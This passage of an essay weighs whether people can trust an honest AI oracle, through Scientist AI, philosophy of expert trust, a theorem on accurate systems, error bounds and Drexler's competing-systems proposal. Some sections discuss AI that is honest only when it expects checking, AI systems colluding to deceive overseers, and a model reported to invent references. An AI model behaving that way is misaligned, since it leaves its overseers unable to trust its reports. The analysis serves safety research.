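To define *R*, the authors sort randomly initialised predictors into groups with similar training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. For example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice.

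This reasoning does not protect against harm that a single mistake can cause. With the same invented figures, one predictor in 100 would make any particular error, and one wrong number is enough to overload the footbridge. The paper's definition of honesty allows for mistakes, and its scope excludes both deliberate misuse by people and harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" due to too little data or computing power. The theorem therefore addresses hidden goals much more than mistakes by an honest oracle.

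Calibrated probabilities would still help the council, which could close the bridge if the oracle gave only a 75% probability that it was safe. But calibration describes how often answers are right across a large set. If a perfectly calibrated oracle gives 100 answers at 99% confidence, about one of them will be wrong, and the stated confidence doesn't show which.

The system may also fail to think of the right theory. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, because there could always be others the searcher hasn't found. They would have the system consider every theory that human scientists have proposed. That should prevent some bad omissions, but it helps least on questions where no person has thought of the right theory, which are among the questions people would most want to ask a superhuman oracle.

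Much of this is still a plan. The 2026 paper gives requirements for converting text into records of who said what, but no finished method. A full-scale system would cost billions of dollars, according to Wiblin's summary. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a system that works as intended could hold beliefs it cannot express in language, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge would be only partly solved.

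### Why people rely on experts they cannot check

People already act on many answers they can't check. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the example of his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer. He had not seen the evidence for it, and for many beliefs of this kind he lacked the training to judge the evidence if he did. He argues that such beliefs can be rational all the same. If *A* is an expert, *B* is a layperson and *p* is a claim, then *B* can be justified in believing *p* when

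*B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p*

Hardwig considers the objection that a responsible person should read up on the subject and decide for themselves. He thinks people who do this would usually end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than the expert's, so it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. For example, a council that overruled its engineers about a bridge after one evening of reading would probably be making a mistake.

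This is a good reason not to demand that users personally verify everything an oracle tells them. But the council still needs good reasons to believe that the oracle has good reasons for its answers, and Hardwig is pessimistic about how well laypeople can judge experts unaided. They can spot only the more obvious frauds, and if they ask a second expert about the first, they are then relying on the second.

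Hardwig also says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. When a patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a medical journal, the chain ends with researchers who studied patients, and other researchers can examine their work. If an oracle gives answers that no person could work out, the chain ends at the oracle. No human expert can confirm that the reasons for those answers are good, unless the oracle can supply something like a machine-checked proof.

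The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a layperson's trust in an expert need not be blind, as Hardwig had claimed it was. For example, jurors who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. In another example, someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a man describing the passing traffic. They have some reason to believe him until they open their eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

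Users can look for evidence about an AI system's reliability, as they would with a witness, by finding out how its developers trained it, which documents it opened and how often it has been right. An agent that cites a trial without opening the results is like a blindfolded witness. If Scientist AI works, its training method would be some evidence of its honesty, much as an eye test is evidence of how well a witness can see.

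Goldman calls his paper exploratory and doesn't claim to have removed every reason for scepticism. Evidence about a witness is also limited, because someone with perfect eyesight can still miss what happened behind a wall. Jurors usually know roughly what a witness couldn't see, but people may not know which facts a superhuman oracle had poor access to.

### Yudkowsky on powers that people could not have invented

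Even a completely reliable oracle might be dangerous. In his 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky notes that politicians can launch nuclear weapons they could never have invented, which he calls casting spells that people couldn't have written themselves. He doesn't propose that people stop, but he thinks it has consequences, and an oracle would take it much further. People would be using powers that no human could have invented to carry out plans that are no wiser than before.

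Yudkowsky worries mostly that an honest answer could be incomplete. Suppose someone asks how to make a crop resist every known pest, and the oracle gives a design that works as described. Yudkowsky asks whether the oracle would also think through the consequences of answering, care about those consequences as people do, and warn people if they were about to lose something they value. An honest oracle need not do any of this. It could believe that the crop will wipe out a species of bee and never mention it, because the question was about pests.

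An oracle could give such warnings only if it knew what people care about. Yudkowsky argues that specifying what people care about is most of the difficulty of building an AI that could safely act on its own, so building an oracle instead saves less work than it seems to. He adds that an oracle that knew what people ought to ask would hardly need people to ask it questions.

The argument is too broad if it applies to every technology that its users don't understand. Most airline passengers couldn't design an aircraft, yet flying is very safe. But other people do understand aircraft, and they have learned what goes wrong from decades of test flights and crash investigations. The politicians in Yudkowsky's example could at least ask physicists what the weapons would do. His argument is much more persuasive when no human expert can understand an answer and people must act on it before they have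 any experience of the results.

A commenter raised a different problem, in which someone asks how to take over the world and gets an answer that works. The answer is honest, accurate, complete and correctly understood, and the harm comes from the person who asked. Bengio's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of misuse. He told Wiblin that he now considers a dictatorship built with AI even more likely than an accidental loss of control.

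### A theorem about systems that never make false claims

A system that never said anything false would be safer than one that was merely honest. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that if people trust such a system, there must be something it cannot answer that they can. The result, which appeared at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, depends on four definitions:

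- An *AI system* takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for instance by answering "don't know". It may behave randomly.
- The system is *accurate* if, on every instance, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it behaves randomly, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- The system is *trusted* by a set of people if every one of them assumes that it is accurate.
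- It is a *human-level reasoning system* if, for every instance to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has a non-zero chance of solving that instance too.

According to the theorem, an AI system that is accurate and trusted by some set of people cannot be a human-level reasoning system. In particular, it falls short at verifying programs, planning, and working out whether a path connects two points in a network.

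The proof for program verification adapts the methods of Gödel and Turing. Let *A* be an AI system that judges whether programs halt on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program *G* that takes as input a program *P* and a record *T* of *A*'s working. *G* checks whether *T* is a valid record of *A* concluding that *P* always halts. If it is, *G* runs *P* on the input (*P*, *T*) and returns something different from what *P* returns. Otherwise, *G* stops at once.

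If *A* is accurate, *G* always halts, because it runs *P* only when *A* has correctly judged that *P* halts. But *A* can never judge that *G* halts. If it could, there would be a record *T* of that judgment, and *G* with the input (*G*, *T*) would have to return something different from what it returns. People who trust *A* can conclude from this argument that *G* halts, while *A* has to abstain.

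Developers could train a new version of *A* to give the right answer for *G*, but the same method would then produce another program that defeats it. A variant of the theorem covers systems whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones, which is closer to what Scientist AI aims for. If such a system always finishes its work, it always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

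The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that there is at least one question the system can't answer, and the question in the proof refers to the system itself. The system might still answer a vast number of useful questions. The theorem also guarantees only that an answer will be missing, not that one will be false, and a missing answer is usually less dangerous. It doesn't cover whether people can check or understand an answer, or whether the answer omits something they need.

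For these reasons, the theorem is weak evidence against relying on an honest oracle. The definition of trust is more useful here. Trust is only an assumption people make, and Panigrahy and Sharan point out that people may trust an inaccurate system or distrust an accurate one. If the council's trust is mistaken, its "proof" that *G* halts fails too.

### A good record on questions people can check

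People could instead judge an oracle by its record. They would ask it many questions whose answers they can check, and trust it on the others if it did well. Suppose its true error rate is *e* and it answers *n* independent questions without a mistake. The chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *e* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05*

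Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) ≈ −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so

*e ≈ 3 / n*

The table gives the exact bound, with the time needed at *DeepFact*'s average of 25 minutes a claim.

| Correct answers, no errors | Error rate could still be | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 13 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 125 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,250 hours |
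| 30,000 | 0.01% | 12,500 hours |

Croesus was on the first row. One right answer about a tortoise, however impressive, couldn't rule out an oracle that was usually wrong.

A record of 300 successes is good enough for many purposes, but at a 1% error rate, a report with 200 claims would have an 87% chance of containing at least one error. The 1% bound also assumes that the checkers recognise every mistake. If they catch only 60% of errors, 300 answers with no errors found are consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.7%.

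More seriously, the bound applies only to questions like the ones people checked. If the oracle is *k* times as likely to be wrong on questions nobody can check, the bound for those is 3*k*/*n*. If *k* is 20, 300 successes still allow an error rate of up to 20% on those questions. Nobody can measure *k* directly, because that would require checking the answers to them.

There are reasons to expect *k* to be greater than 1. Developers can train a system most easily on tasks with checkable answers, so it will tend to be best at those. Questions that people can settle also tend to have more published evidence, which the system can use. Epoch AI's tests suggest that scores on ordinary benchmarks can be poor predictors of performance on open-ended work.

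A good record is even weaker evidence of honesty. A system that told the truth only when it expected a check could also get 300 questions right. Armstrong's plan to choose the test questions after the oracle has answered would make this harder, but he could choose only questions that people can check, and the system might recognise those.

Testers could reduce the problem by asking questions that nobody can answer yet but that events will soon settle. For example, the council could ask for the strength of 30 bridges that engineers are due to test next month. The results couldn't be in the oracle's training data, and the council wouldn't know them either when the oracle answered. Such questions are more like the ones people want to rely on the oracle for. They are still a poor substitute for questions about outcomes that take decades to appear, such as the effects of a pension reform.

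### Abstaining when the answer is uncertain

An honest oracle can decline to answer when it isn't sure. How sure it should be depends on what is at stake. If acting on a wrong answer would cost *L* and going without an answer would cost *K*, a calibrated system with confidence *p* should answer only when

*(1 − p) × L < K*

If a collapsed bridge would be 1,000 times as bad as a cancelled fireworks display, the oracle should be more than 99.9% confident before it tells the council to go ahead.

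Scientist AI would use a related rule. Its safety filter estimates the chance of harm if it releases an answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by at least a set amount.

Both rules protect people from errors only when the system is uncertain about its answer. If the drawings of the footbridge are wrong and Scientist AI is confident in them, it will give the wrong limit, and its filter will also underestimate the danger because the same predictor supplies both numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar problem in the medical reference test, where it declined many requests but still made up some of the references it gave.

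Abstaining can also be dangerous. If a town asks whether to evacuate the houses below a cracked dam and the answer is "no prediction", the residents may stay. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis.

It also warns that many individually acceptable answers could add up to serious harm. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, just under the filter's threshold, and the increases add together. After 100 answers, a risk that began at 0.1% would be about 13%. A filter that judges answers one at a time would let them all through, so the system also needs a limit on the total increase.

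### Asking follow-up questions

The natural way to clear up a misunderstanding is to ask a follow-up question. According to Herodotus, when Croesus complained to Delphi after his defeat, the oracle replied that he should have asked which empire it meant. The council could likewise ask whether the limit still holds if everyone stands at one end.

Before the war, Croesus had also asked how long he would rule. The oracle told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes. He took this to mean that he was safe, but it referred to Cyrus, the Persian king, whose parents came from different peoples. A follow-up answer can be misread just as the first one can.

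Users can also find omissions by asking follow-up questions, if they think of the right ones. "What could go wrong that I haven't asked about?" is a good general question. An honest oracle would answer it as well as it could, but would still leave out anything it had failed to consider.

Scientist AI is supposed to let users question any part of an explanation in more and more detail. But Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 that its quick, intuitive answers would often be more precise than its explanations and would generally remain uninterpretable. They compared this to a physicist who knows the laws of flowing water but may be unable to put into words the quick approximations useful in daily life. Explanations can also make people too trusting, as they did in the experiment with articles about endangered animals.

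### Acting in reversible steps

The 2012 advice to prefer reversible solutions is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know what kind of mistake the oracle made. The council could let 50 people onto the bridge, measure how far it bends, and admit 50 more. Thin steel, swaying and a crowd at one end could all show up in the measurements before the bridge failed.

This works only if the harm appears early and people are looking for it. Small cracks might grow in the steel for years after a festival that seemed to go well. A government could try a pension reform in one region, but the people who join at 30 won't retire for decades, and by then the rest of the country may have adopted it. Some actions also can't be tried on a small scale. For example, Croesus couldn't fight a tenth of his war and then undo it if it went badly.

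### Drexler's competing systems

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on AI, proposes dividing the work to avoid depending on the honesty of any single system. Several AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, advised by other AI systems that compete to find problems with it. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

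The obvious danger is that the AI systems will work together to deceive people. Drexler argues that designers can make this very difficult, and that it helps to use many systems with different training and opposed objectives. Designers should also limit how the systems communicate, give each one only the information it needs, and have them make one-off decisions so that they can't build up cooperation over time. A single dissenting system should be enough to expose a deception. He points out that these are sensible ways to organise such systems in any case, much as companies use auditors and competing suppliers.

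The proposal deals with lies better than the other safeguards do, and it can also catch omissions. If one system leaves out the fact that crowds make bridges sway, a rival has an incentive to point it out. If five critics each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%.

But critics can make the same mistake without colluding. They may have learned from the same textbooks or trusted the same drawings. Let *s* be the share of flaws that no critic can see, *c* the chance that a critic notices any other flaw, and *k* the number of critics. The share of flaws that every critic misses is then

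*s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)ᵏ*

If *s* is 10% and the other figures stay the same, the critics miss about 13% of flaws, and adding critics cannot bring this below 10%. Drexler's conditions are designed to prevent deception. Using systems with different training should also reduce shared mistakes, but it can't remove them if all the available evidence is misleading. People can also share mistakes with AI critics, as the students in *DeepFact* did with their first AI verifier.

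People also have to decide which critic is right. Goldman studied this problem, in which a novice has to choose between rival experts on a subject the novice doesn't understand. If one critic says the bridge will sway and another says it won't, the council can check each critic's track record or pay for a physical test. If it can do neither, the disagreement is still a reason to wait. Hearing both sides may not be enough, since people in the debate experiment did only a little better than guessing.

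Drexler argues for his proposal but doesn't report testing it. He also accepts that well-behaved AI wouldn't be enough, because the people who deploy it might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious.
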